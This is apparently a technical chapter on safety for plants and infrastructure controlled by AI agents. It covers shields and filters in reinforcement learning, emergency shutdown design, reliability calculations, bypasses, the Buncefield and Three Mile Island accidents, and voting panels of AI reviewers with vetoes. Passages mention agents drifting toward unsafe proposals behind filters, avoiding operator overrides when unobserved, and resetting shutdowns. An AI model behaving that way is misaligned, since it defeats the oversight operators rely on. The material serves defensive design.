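Automatic filters create the opposite problem, because an agent can learn to depend on them. At 9 metres in the 10-metre tank, the barrier filter reduces a proposed inflow of 0.30 to 0.15. If the agent receives the same reward as for proposing 0.15 itself, the reward does not favour the safe command, and the agent's proposals may drift upwards without visibly affecting the tank. If the filter then fails, an inflow of 0.30 fills the last metre in four minutes, compared with ten minutes at 0.15.

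Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields, recognised that if an agent gets the ordinary reward after a shield corrects an unsafe choice, such choices can become part of its best policy. The shield must then remain in place after training. They also considered penalising each unsafe proposal, which teaches the agent to avoid such proposals but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

Training with the filter also has advantages. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), Federico Pizarro Bejarano, Lukas Brunke and Angela Schoellig tested the idea on simulated systems and a small real drone. They found that a controller performs better if it learns to account for the filter than if engineers add the filter after training. But the operator then can't treat the filter as a temporary aid.

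This dependence can go unnoticed when the plant runs well. In three of Rosenthal's five scenarios at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 proposals in every run and substituted the specification. The column performed at least as well as it did with the agent alone, although the agent had no influence after the first step. Operators should therefore record the difference between each proposed and executed command, and test the agent in a simulator with the filter off.

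Penalizing an agent for corrections would keep its proposals closer to safe values, but it would also reward the agent for avoiding correction, which safe interruptibility is supposed to prevent. Designers can manage this conflict by treating automatic filters and operator overrides differently. If a filter uses a fixed formula that the agent can't alter or deceive, its corrections can carry a penalty, because the agent can avoid them only by proposing safer commands. An agent can sometimes avoid an operator's override by acting when nobody is watching, so its learning should exclude those overrides.

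## Emergency shutdown systems in industrial plants

Refineries and chemical plants rely on safety instrumented systems to shut them down when no override can keep a process within its limits or when the controller has failed.

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides an emergency shutdown system into three parts. Input elements, mostly sensors and pushbuttons, detect the dangerous condition. A logic solver, usually a programmable controller, decides whether to act. Final elements, such as valves, motors and circuit breakers, change the state of the plant.

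A safety instrumented function is a chain of devices that deals with one hazard. In Lundteigen's example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank, and a logic solver compares the reading with a "high-high" limit, which is above the "high" limit that only triggers an alarm. If the pressure exceeds the high-high limit, the logic solver switches off a small electrical valve, called a solenoid valve, which causes a much larger shutdown valve to close.

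### Separation from ordinary control

Shutdown systems have to be separate from one another and from the ordinary controls. Lundteigen's test for this is whether each system has its own input elements, logic solver and final elements.

On an offshore oil and gas platform, the process shutdown system stops machines and closes valves on a single unit. If it fails, the emergency shutdown system acts on the whole platform and can cut the main power. A fire and gas system detects leaks, starts the fire pumps and can trigger the emergency shutdown. If all three systems ran on one logic solver, a single failure could disable them together.

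The process and emergency shutdown systems are sometimes only partly separate. To save space and money, a plant may have them share a valve, with a separate solenoid for each. Either system can close the valve, but neither can if the valve jams. In railway signalling, the same system directs the trains and keeps them apart, so engineers build all of it to the standard of a safety system.

Attackers have also targeted shutdown systems themselves, so separation has to cover networks and maintenance computers as well as sensors and valves.

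### Fail-safe wiring

Designers assume that wires will break and power will fail. In most shutdown functions, an electric current holds a valve open against a spring, and the logic solver closes the valve by cutting the current. A power failure or a severed cable also cuts the current and closes the valve.

Sensors need a similar arrangement. Many industrial sensors report their reading as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If 4 milliamps means that the town's tank is empty and 20 means that it is full to 5 metres, the 4.5-metre limit corresponds to 18.4 milliamps. A broken wire carries no current, which a carelessly written program would treat as an empty tank. Because no valid reading is below 4 milliamps, the logic solver can detect the fault and trip. Lundteigen notes that a transmitter can also force its output outside the valid range when it detects an internal fault.

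The right response to a fault depends on the plant's safe state. Lundteigen points out that some chemical plants must keep running until a reaction is complete, and that a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water flowing. A spring can close a valve without power, but a cooling pump needs a backup power supply.

Fail-safe design also causes unneeded shutdowns, or spurious trips, because a blown fuse stops a plant that was running safely.

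### Latching and manual reset

Suppose a faulty agent fills the town's tank to 4.5 metres and the protection system closes the inlet valve. The town keeps drawing water, so the level drops below the limit within seconds. If the protection system then reopened the valve and restarted the pump, the agent would fill the tank to 4.5 metres again, and the cycle would repeat until something broke.

A latch prevents this by keeping the function tripped until somebody resets it. Let $c_k$ be true if the water is at or above the limit at step $k$, and let $r_k$ be true if somebody presses reset. The function is tripped, $T_k$, when

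$$T_k = c_k \vee (T_{k-1} \wedge \neg r_k)$$

The trip starts when the water level reaches the limit, which makes $c_k$ true, and continues after the water has dropped. Pressing reset ends the trip only if the level is below the limit, because otherwise $c_k$ keeps the trip state $T_k$ true. Reset should clear the latch without starting the pump, so that restarting takes a second, deliberate command.

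An agent that can reset an emergency shutdown could restart the process before anyone fixes the fault. If a tank's level sensor were stuck, for example, the agent could reset the shutdown and keep filling the tank based on the same faulty reading. The reset should therefore require a physical button or an account that the agent cannot use. Some plants put the button next to the valve so that whoever resets the shutdown has to look at the equipment first.

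### Safety integrity levels

A safety function that rarely has to act can fail without anybody noticing. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, divides this probability into four bands called safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that must act more than once a year or continuously, the standard uses the hourly rate of dangerous failures instead.

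| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. Suppose control failures would overfill the town's tank once in 10 years, and the town will accept one flood in 2,000 years. The protection may then fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

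Lundteigen warns that a higher safety integrity level (SIL) does not always mean more safety. It usually requires a more complicated system, which is harder to maintain and may stop production more often. Process plants generally use several layers of protection at SIL 1 or 2, and occasionally 3. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 because no other system would prevent a collision if it failed.

### How many sensors must agree

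The most troublesome failures are dangerous and undetected, such as a level switch that has seized in its normal position. Only a test or a real emergency reveals them. Suppose that a sensor fails in this way at a rate $\lambda$ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about once in 114 years, and that technicians test it every year, so $T = 8{,}760$ hours. The probability that it has failed $t$ hours after a test is approximately $\lambda t$. This grows from zero to 0.00876 by the next test, and its average is half of that:

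$$PFD_{1oo1} = \frac{\lambda T}{2} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-3}$$

The subscript means "one out of one". In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either of two sensors can trip the plant, so the protection fails only if both have failed. If they fail independently, the probability at time $t$ is $(\lambda t)^2$, and the average over the year is

$$PFD_{1oo2} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-5}$$

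In a two-out-of-three arrangement, two sensors must agree before the plant trips. The protection fails if any two have failed, and since there are three possible pairs, the average is three times as high:

$$PFD_{2oo3} = (\lambda T)^2 \approx 7.7 \times 10^{-5}$$

On these figures, a second sensor makes a missed trip about 170 times less likely. But real sensors do not fail independently. The same technician may set them all wrongly, or the same sludge may block them. Engineers represent this with a factor $\beta$, the share of failures that disable all the sensors at once. If $\beta$ is 5 per cent, common causes add

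$$\beta\,\frac{\lambda T}{2} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-4}$$

This is more than eight times the figure for one-out-of-two, so the second sensor now makes a missed trip only about 18 times less likely. A third or fourth identical sensor would barely help. Using sensors that work on different principles, and having different technicians maintain them, reduces $\beta$. Shared causes of failure limit how much any vote can improve reliability, including votes among AI reviewers that run on the same model.

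Sensors can also fail by reporting a danger that does not exist. If each sensor does this at a rate $\lambda_S$, a single-sensor system trips spuriously at rate $\lambda_S$ and a one-out-of-two system at $2\lambda_S$. A two-out-of-three system trips spuriously only if a second sensor gives a false signal before technicians repair the first, which takes time $r$. Any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the other two second, so the rate is $3\lambda_S \times 2\lambda_S r = 6\lambda_S^2 r$.

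The table uses a $\lambda_S$ of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a repair time of 24 hours. The last column ignores common causes.

| Arrangement | Missed trip, independent failures | Missed trip, 5% common cause | Rate of spurious trips | One spurious trip in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | $\lambda_S$ | 11 years |
| One out of two | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | $2\lambda_S$ | 6 years |
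| Two out of three | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | $6\lambda_S^2 r$ | 7,900 years |

If 5 per cent of false signals also have a common cause, the 7,900 years shrink to about 220, still far better than 6. Common causes also reduce one-out-of-two's threefold advantage in missed trips to about a fifth. A plant with costly shutdowns therefore gives up little safety by choosing two-out-of-three.

Many nuclear reactors use two-out-of-four logic. A missed trip requires three failures, and technicians can take one channel out of service for testing while the others continue as a two-out-of-three system. With the same sensors, independent failures would contribute $(\lambda T)^3$, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷, to the probability of a missed trip, while common causes would still contribute about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

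The integrity level applies to the whole function, including the valve. Suppose the logic solver has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and a single shutdown valve fails dangerously at 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. With a yearly test, the valve contributes 8.8 × 10⁻³. The total is about 1.3 × 10⁻² with one sensor, which is SIL 1, and 9.1 × 10⁻³ with two, which is barely SIL 2. Testing the valve every six months would halve its contribution and lower the total with two sensors to 4.7 × 10⁻³, a bigger improvement than any number of extra sensors could make.

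### Managing a bypass

Like tests and repairs, start-up can require a bypass, for example when a low-pressure trip would stop a compressor before it had built up pressure. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* (2021), guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists other names for bypassing, including "impairing" and "jumpering" (bypassing a circuit with a wire).

IEC 61511, which adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry, permits bypasses under certain conditions. According to the trade website Instrumentation Tools, a plant must put compensating measures in place when a bypass begins and limit both its duration and the operating conditions. Norway's Activities Regulations for offshore petroleum similarly require operators to decide on compensating measures in advance, introduce them as quickly as possible, and know the status of every bypass at all times.

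Suppose a technician needs to bypass the high-level sensor on the town's tank for an hour while replacing it. Someone else should authorise the bypass, after finding out what the sensor protects against. AIChE recommends checking the plant's hazard analysis, because most instruments are there for a reason that may not be obvious.

A person who watches the water and can close a valve by hand could replace the sensor for that hour. But if the pump sticks at full flow, the water takes only 500 seconds to rise from 4.5 metres to the brim, so a check every ten minutes could come too late. If operators keep the level below 3.5 metres during the bypass, they have 25 minutes, and a check every ten minutes is enough. If an agent controls the pump, they should also suspend the agent's control for the hour.

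The time limit on a bypass should come from the reliability calculation. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says the maximum duration has to match the repair time or test interval engineers assumed when they verified the integrity level. A bypassed function fails on every demand, so the fraction of the year it spends in bypass adds to its average failure probability. For a single sensor like the one above, 38 hours of bypass a year doubles that probability. For a one-out-of-two pair with common-cause failures, about two hours a year with both sensors in bypass doubles it.

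Designers of a two-out-of-three system must choose how it operates when one sensor is bypassed. If either remaining sensor can trip the plant, the protection remains strong but spurious trips become more likely. If both must agree, a single dangerous failure disables the protection, and the average failure probability rises to $\lambda T$, or 8.8 × 10⁻³, twice that of a single sensor.

An active bypass should stay visible on the operators' screen, with an alarm when its time runs out. The record should state who approved it, why, when it began and what replaced the protection, so that the next shift knows about it. Instrumentation Tools also calls for a management system to ensure that staff remove a bypass once the reason for it has ended. When staff restore the function, they should check that it works again.

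Plants seldom publish how long their bypasses last. Kenexis calculates that a plant with 100 safety instruments, each of which fails once in 20 years and takes 72 hours to repair, should record about five failures and 360 hours of bypass a year. A much higher total means that instruments fail more often than the designers assumed, that repairs take longer, or that staff use bypasses for other purposes.

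*Inhibits and Overrides* (2011), a Norwegian master's thesis, analysed operators' logs from several installations of the oil company Statoil. It looked for long-lasting bypasses and for redundant signals that were bypassed at the same time, which defeats the purpose of having several sensors. Any plant that keeps such logs could run the same search automatically.

### Buncefield, 2005

The Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011) is the official account, by two British regulators, of an explosion at a fuel depot north of London. A pipeline began delivering petrol to the depot's Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. A gauge measured the petrol level, and three control-room alarms relied on its readings. An independent high-level switch was supposed to sound another alarm and automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

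At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the display showed a constant level while the tank kept filling. None of the three alarms sounded because they all depended on the gauge. The switch did not react either. Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37 and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

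The switch had a test lever, which was horizontal in normal operation and raised to simulate a full tank. The manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and technicians tested that version by lowering the lever. On a high-level switch such as Tank 912's, lowering the lever disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only to deter tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a test.

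The formulas for missed trips assume that a test leaves the sensor working. At Buncefield, the test could disable the sensor, so testing more often would not have helped. A final check with the lever in its normal position might have revealed the fault. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes cleared the fault by raising the gauge and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. Later versions of the gauge's software could raise an alarm if the level stayed constant while fuel was flowing in. This check catches a stuck sensor even when its readings arrive on time.

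The control-room screen also had a red "stop" button for closing the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know that. To stop two of the three pipelines, supervisors had to telephone another terminal, rely on the high-level switch, or have someone use an alarm point on the neighbouring site. An untested emergency stop may not be connected to anything, and the same is true of a button meant to revoke an AI agent's credentials.

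Tank 912 had gone without a working switch for about 12 weeks in 2004, after staff learned that the old one was broken. Tank 911, which was very busy, had operated without one for at least nine months. The 12 weeks come to about 2,000 hours, more than five times Kenexis's yearly allowance for a plant with 100 instruments. Nobody had formally bypassed these switches, but the tanks had no more protection than a bypass would have left them.

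The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but the same contractor looked after both, and the same managers failed to respond to signs of trouble. $\beta$ represents shared causes like these, which a wiring diagram would not show. The courts convicted five companies, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million. The manufacturer of the switch and the contractor that installed it were each fined £1,000.

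### Three Mile Island, 1979

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an automatic safety system worked, but the operators reduced its output. A presidential commission under John Kemeny conducted the main inquiry and published its report, *The Need for Change*, in 1979.

On 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the valve had received the signal to close. The light did not depend on the valve's actual position, so the operators thought the valve was shut while cooling water escaped through it.

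About two minutes after the accident began, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected around 3,800 litres of water per minute. Less than three minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut the flow from the other to under 380 litres per minute. They were worried about the pressuriser, a vessel that regulates the pressure and normally contains both water and steam. Its water level was rising, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. The level was misleading because the reactor was losing water while steam formed elsewhere in the system and pushed water into the pressuriser.

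After 2 hours and 22 minutes, operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one. By then the core was severely damaged, and later inspections found that about half of it had melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It expected the escaped radiation to have a negligible effect on people's physical health.

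Two valves in the backup water supply to the steam generators were also closed when they should have been open, much like a forgotten bypass. Staff had closed them for a test two days earlier, and the commission could not establish whether staff had reopened them afterwards. An operator found them closed after eight minutes. The commission judged that the delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

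Operators need some way to reduce emergency cooling, because the pumps can start unnecessarily and, if nobody could stop them, would fill the system and force water out through the relief valves. In April 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore told operators of similar reactors when they could stop the pumps. One condition was that the pumps had run for 20 minutes and the cooling water was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. This works like a permissive for a human override. It depends on whether the core has enough liquid water around it, which the pressuriser level had not shown.

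The same rule would suit an AI agent that has permission to end an emergency action. Before the agent ends the action, a separate system should check measurements that directly show whether the plant is safe. Otherwise, the agent may conclude that the emergency is over based on the same misleading reading that caused the trouble.

### AI in and beside shutdown systems

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers AI that runs inside a safety function, AI that engineers use to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. The last case applies to an agent that runs a pump or a distillation column that has a conventional shutdown system.

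The rules for AI inside a safety function are still changing. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, contains little about AI, but its software tables list using AI to correct faults as not recommended at SIL 2 and above. Voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

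The new edition sorts AI software into classes. Under the definitions in TR 5469, developers can build and check class I software using existing safety standards. Class II software does not fully fit those standards, but other known methods can cover what they miss. No adequate set of methods exists yet for class III. A large language model would presumably belong in class III, because nobody can review how it will respond to every input.

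The draft scope of the first part of BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes class I software, and class II software if developers meet additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. It makes no such provision for class III software, although the hardware that runs it can have an integrity level. The draft scope of the part on software mentions classes II and III together, but its wording leaves the status of class III unclear.

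TS 22440 has also been in development, and ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, only in April 2026. In ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal*, the scope of the second part includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. For process plants, the 2026 edition of the IEC 61511 collection still contains the main requirements from 2016, with a 2017 amendment.

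It is therefore much easier at present to keep AI out of the shutdown system and use it only for ordinary control. The agent then needs no integrity level of its own, as long as nobody relies on it for protection. But its behaviour still affects the plant's safety, because it influences how often the shutdown system has to act.

Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about once in 11 years. Suppose the town's tank has a single protective sensor with a failure probability of 4.4 × 10⁻³, and the rest of the protection always works. A demand every 11 years then leads to a flood about once in 2,600 years. If an agent instead drives the water up to the limit every month, the next demand after the sensor fails will probably arrive before the next yearly test, and the tank will overflow. Floods then happen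 about once in 120 years with the same protection.

An engineer who adds an agent to a plant has to know how often the agent triggers the safety functions. Operators can measure this in a simulator before the agent takes control and count real trips afterwards. If they count more trips than the designers assumed, they should restrict the agent or recalculate the protection, even if every trip has worked.

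## Vetoes in decisions made by several agents

In a two-out-of-three shutdown system, all the sensors measure the same quantity, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. Some designers now put an AI agent's proposed action to a similar vote, but the voters are reviewers with different specialities, such as security, cost or backups. One reviewer can be right to object while all the others are right that the action causes no problem in their own fields. The voting rule determines whether that one objection stops the action.

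### Agreement without judgement

Voting among computers is much older than AI reviewers. A large database keeps copies of its data on several servers, which must apply the same changes in the same order to keep the copies consistent. Consensus protocols such as Paxos and Raft ensure this. In a group of five, a leading server sends each command to the others, and the command becomes final once three of the five have stored it. The database can therefore survive the loss of any two servers. PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance) also tolerates servers that send false messages, and needs at least $3f+1$ servers to tolerate $f$ of them.

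Servers in these protocols don't check whether a command is a good idea before voting for it. He and Yu point out that if an authorised agent orders the deletion of a database's only restore points, Paxos, Raft and PBFT will carry out the deletion on every server. Adding servers only makes the deletion more reliable, so someone has to judge the command before it enters the protocol.

When several reviewers decide by an ordinary vote, enough approvals can outweigh any objection. Some voters can be made veto holders, which means that a rejection from any one of them blocks the action, however many others approve it.

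### Four voting rules

Suppose six AI reviewers score each deletion the online shop's agents propose, from 0 (reject) to 1 (approve). An agent proposes deleting `orders-archive`. The reviewers for cost, capacity, security, performance and scheduling give this 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, but the recovery reviewer gives it 0 because no other copy exists. The agent also proposes deleting a spare copy of a test database. The scheduling reviewer gives this 0.2 because it rates the weekend as a better time, and the others give it 0.8 or 0.9.

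| Rule | Delete the only copy | Delete a spare copy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Approved, 5 to 1 | Approved, 5 to 1 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | Approved, 0.70 | Approved, 0.77 |
| Unanimity | Refused | Refused |
| Four approvals, with a veto for the recovery reviewer | Refused | Approved |

Only the last rule gets both cases right, because the shop decided beforehand which speciality's objections should be final. This rule combines a veto with a quorum, meaning the number and kinds of approvals an action needs.

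With $n$ equally weighted reviewers and a threshold $\tau$, the others outvote a score of zero whenever their own average is at least

$$\frac{n\tau}{n-1}$$

If approval requires an average score of 0.6 and one of six reviewers scores an action at zero, the other five must average 0.72 for it to pass. With twenty reviewers, the other nineteen must average only 0.63, so each added reviewer makes a grave objection easier to outvote.

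The shop could instead give the recovery reviewer more weight. With over 40 per cent of the total, a zero from it would always keep the average below 0.6. But its approval would carry the same weight. At 41 per cent, full marks from it would pass an action even if the other five reviewers averaged only 0.33. A veto is safer because it lets the reviewer block actions without also giving its approval more weight.

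*Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), a study from the Spanish bank Santander, compared such rules on real language models. Six reviewers, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, assessed six designs for a Byzantine consensus protocol, all of which had already met the study's fixed requirements. Each reviewer had its own speciality, such as proofs, simplicity or efficiency.

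When acceptance had to be unanimous, the reviewers accepted none of the six designs, because those concerned with proofs objected to the efficient designs and those concerned with efficiency objected to the designs with the clearest proofs. When acceptance depended on an average score with a threshold of 0.6, they accepted all six.

The reviewers then designed a compromise procedure. It rejects a design if another is at least as good in every reviewer's opinion and better in at least one's. It also rejects a design if any reviewer scores it far below that reviewer's favourite. The remaining designs go through a limited number of rounds in which the required support falls, and a design passes only if no valid objection remains. This procedure accepted two designs. After five of the six reviewers voted to change its parameters, it accepted three.

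The study ran each procedure once and had no independent measure of which designs deserved acceptance, so it doesn't show that accepting three designs was better than accepting none or all six. But the choice of rule mattered a lot, since the same designs were all rejected under one rule and all accepted under another.

### The Distributed Trust Framework's rule

The Distributed Trust Framework, which issues a credential for one approved action at a time, uses a quorum with veto holders. Each of its evaluators can approve, reject or abstain. If $\mathcal{A}^+$ is the set of evaluators that approve and $\mathcal{A}^-$ the set that reject, the decision is

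$$q = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if a veto holder rejects or } |\mathcal{A}^-| \geq r \\ \text{approve} & \text{if no veto holder rejects, } |\mathcal{A}^-| < r \text{ and } |\mathcal{A}^+| \geq k \\ \text{escalate} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The approval threshold $k$ and the rejection threshold $r$ depend on the risk. Escalation sends the request to a person or a stricter procedure.

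The rejection threshold lets a minority of agents block an action even if none of them holds a veto. Some evidence supports this for language models, which tend to be too agreeable as judges. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) compared ways of combining several models' judgements of whether an output is valid. Marking an output as invalid whenever four models rejected it had a maximum error of 2.8 per cent and worked better than a majority vote.

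He and Yu's prototype has seven evaluators in five classes:

- two policy evaluators, which apply written rules
- two dependency-state evaluators, which check what else relies on the resource
- one risk evaluator
- one simulation evaluator, which predicts the effects
- one human-escalation adapter, which brings in a person

Low-risk changes need three approvals from at least two classes, and high-risk changes need four from at least three classes. For protected resources, the dependency-state and human-escalation classes also hold vetoes, for a total of three veto holders. The cases below concern a high-risk request to terminate a protected server. They assume that $r = 3$, because He and Yu don't give the prototype's rejection threshold.

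| Votes | Result by the formula |
|---|---|
| Six approve, one dependency evaluator rejects | Reject |
| Four approve; one policy evaluator, risk and simulation reject | Reject |
| Three approve, four abstain | Escalate |
| Six approve, the human abstains | Approve |
| Both policy evaluators, risk and simulation approve; no veto holder answers | Approve |
| Both policy and both dependency evaluators approve; the others abstain | Approve |

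### When a veto holder does not answer

The last three approvals in the table are questionable because the formula counts the human's abstention as no objection. A person who abstains because there is too little evidence to judge therefore has the same effect as one who has no concerns.

When no veto holder answers, the formula approves the termination of a protected server that neither a person nor a dependency evaluator has examined. In their text, however, He and Yu write that the framework rejects or escalates a request if a required class of evaluators is missing, and that the prototype escalates it. But the formula has no term for required classes, and He and Yu don't specify whether holding a veto makes a class required. A system that implemented the formula and the minimum of three classes would still approve the request, because policy, risk and simulation meet that minimum.

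In the final case, the four approvals come from only two classes. The formula results in approval because it counts evaluators, but the prototype's stated threshold requires approval from a third class.

A safer rule for protected resources would also require at least one approval from each class that holds a veto:

$$\forall c \in C_{veto}\ \exists v \in c:\ d_v = \text{approve}$$

Here $C_{veto}$ is the set of those classes and $d_v$ is the vote of evaluator $v$. If this condition fails and nobody has rejected the request, the framework should escalate it. This changes the formula's result in all three cases, because the human has not approved any of them. However, a sleeping person can delay the termination, so the operator needs a deadline and a deputy.

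Treating silence as rejection also works badly when most requests are harmless. In *Beyond Consensus*, a voting rule that counted missing votes as "invalid" did badly because few outputs in the dataset were actually invalid. The default for a missing vote should therefore depend on the action, as it does for missing sensor readings.

He and Yu's test of the framework provides little evidence about human vetoes, because nearly all the decisions came too fast for a person to have read the request and voted.

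### Combining facts before voting

Reviewers can also disagree about the facts, and a vote can hide that disagreement before anyone applies a safety rule. Shan, Zhang and Liu studied this in *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Three models read the same report of a software vulnerability and filled in a form. A fixed policy then chose an action, such as patching immediately or only monitoring.

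In one case, two models recorded that an exploit for the vulnerability was confirmed, and the third recorded "unknown". By majority vote, the shared record was set to "confirmed", which under the policy required an immediate patch. The benchmark's correct answer was to make no decision, because the evidence conflicted.

Shan and colleagues' alternative marks a field as conflicting unless all three models agree. A gate then tries every possible value for the unresolved fields. If $\mathcal{C}(s)$ is the set of complete states that fit the record $s$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the gate permits an action only when

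$$|\{\pi(c) : c \in \mathcal{C}(s)\}| = 1$$

which means that every possibility leads to the same action.

Suppose three agents report on the town's water tank. They agree that the level is 2 metres, but one of them can't determine whether the inlet valve is open. The pump should start if the valve is open and stay off if it is closed, so the gate abstains. If the agents agree on a level of 4.6 metres, the pump should stay off in either case, so the gate can decide without the valve's position.

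Shan and colleagues proved that if a method of merging reports preserves more disagreement, it never authorises an action that a less cautious method would not. Preserving disagreement leaves more possible states, which can add to the list of actions the gate does not authorise but cannot remove any from it.

They tested several ways of merging on 36 recorded cases. In 12 of them, the system should have abstained.

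| How the reports are merged | Wrongly decided, out of 12 | Decided, of the 24 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement counts as a conflict | 0 | 71% |
| Majority vote on each field | 1 | 83% |
| The last report replaces the others | 2 to 4, depending on the order | 79 to 92% |
| One definite value overrides "unknown" | 6 | 88% |

The top two rows differ by one case, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its benefit. The benchmark's correct answers also came from the policy that the gate used. The bottom row has a clearer lesson, that one agent's definite answer should not override another's uncertainty. None of these methods detects an error that all three models share.

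### Semantic Quorum Assurance

Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu's proposal for a panel of AI reviewers, makes the strength of the vote depend on the risk. The risk score described earlier combines uncertainty with a base score, which is

$$R_{base} = \max(B \cdot P,\ \gamma I,\ \lambda D)$$

$B$ is the share of the infrastructure the change affects, $P$ the level of privilege it needs, $I$ how irreversible it is, and $D$ how sensitive the data is. The operator sets $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. For example, a deletion of backup files might have $B = 0.2$, $P = 0.5$, $I = 1$ and $D = 0.6$, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.8$. The three terms are then 0.10, 0.90 and 0.48, and the base score is the largest, 0.90. Their average would be only 0.49, because the small number of affected resources would offset the deletion's irreversibility.

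The panel approves a change only if six conditions hold:

1. **Correct panel.** The reviewers are the ones that a fixed procedure selects. The gate repeats the selection, so nobody can substitute more lenient reviewers.
2. **Diversity.** No two reviewers' mistakes have a correlation above a limit $\varepsilon(R)$, which becomes stricter as the risk rises.
3. **Weighted approval.** The approvals reach a threshold $\tau(R)$, which rises with the risk.
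4. **No confident veto.** No reviewer in a critical role rejects the change with confidence of at least $\theta_{veto}$.
5. **Valid signatures.** Each reviewer has signed its vote.
6. **Matching records.** All the votes refer to the same change, the same evidence and the current state of the system.

The third and fourth conditions do the voting. Each reviewer $i$ has a weight $w_i$ for its expertise and a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and the approvals must satisfy

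$$\sum_{i\ \text{approves}} w_i c_i \geq \tau(R)$$

Suppose seven reviewers each have a weight of 1, the approval threshold is 4.5 and the veto threshold is 0.8. Six reviewers approve the deletion with confidence 0.9, for a total of 5.4. The backup reviewer, whose role is critical, rejects it. If its confidence is 0.85, the veto blocks the deletion. If its confidence is 0.75, the deletion goes ahead, because a rejection below the veto threshold adds nothing to the total and doesn't block the decision.

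The 0.8 confidence threshold for vetoes reduces false vetoes, but it can also block justified ones when evidence is sparse. This is because the control system calculates each reviewer's confidence from its past reliability and the quality of the evidence, not from the confidence the model reports. The higher approval threshold for poorly documented changes only partly compensates. A reviewer that can't find a current backup should be able to escalate the request even when it isn't confident enough to veto it, but the predicate doesn't include escalation as an outcome.

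### The test on 500 changes

He and Yu tested the panel on the same 500 scenarios they used for their fixed rules. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to set the weights and thresholds and kept the other 400 for the test. They ran each safe or unsafe test scenario five times, which gave 600 unsafe trials and 1,250 safe ones.

| Review | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
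|---|---|---|
| The proposing agent reviews itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel that uses one model throughout | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full panel without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full panel without the diversity requirement | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full panel without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full panel with generic reviewers instead of specialists | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The fall from 18.5 to 0.3 per cent comes from comparing a panel with an agent that checks its own work, so the other rows are more useful for explaining why the panel succeeded. Specialised roles made a big difference to both kinds of error. The panel that used one model throughout was no better at catching unsafe changes than the self-reviewing agent, though its model was small, which may partly explain the poor result.

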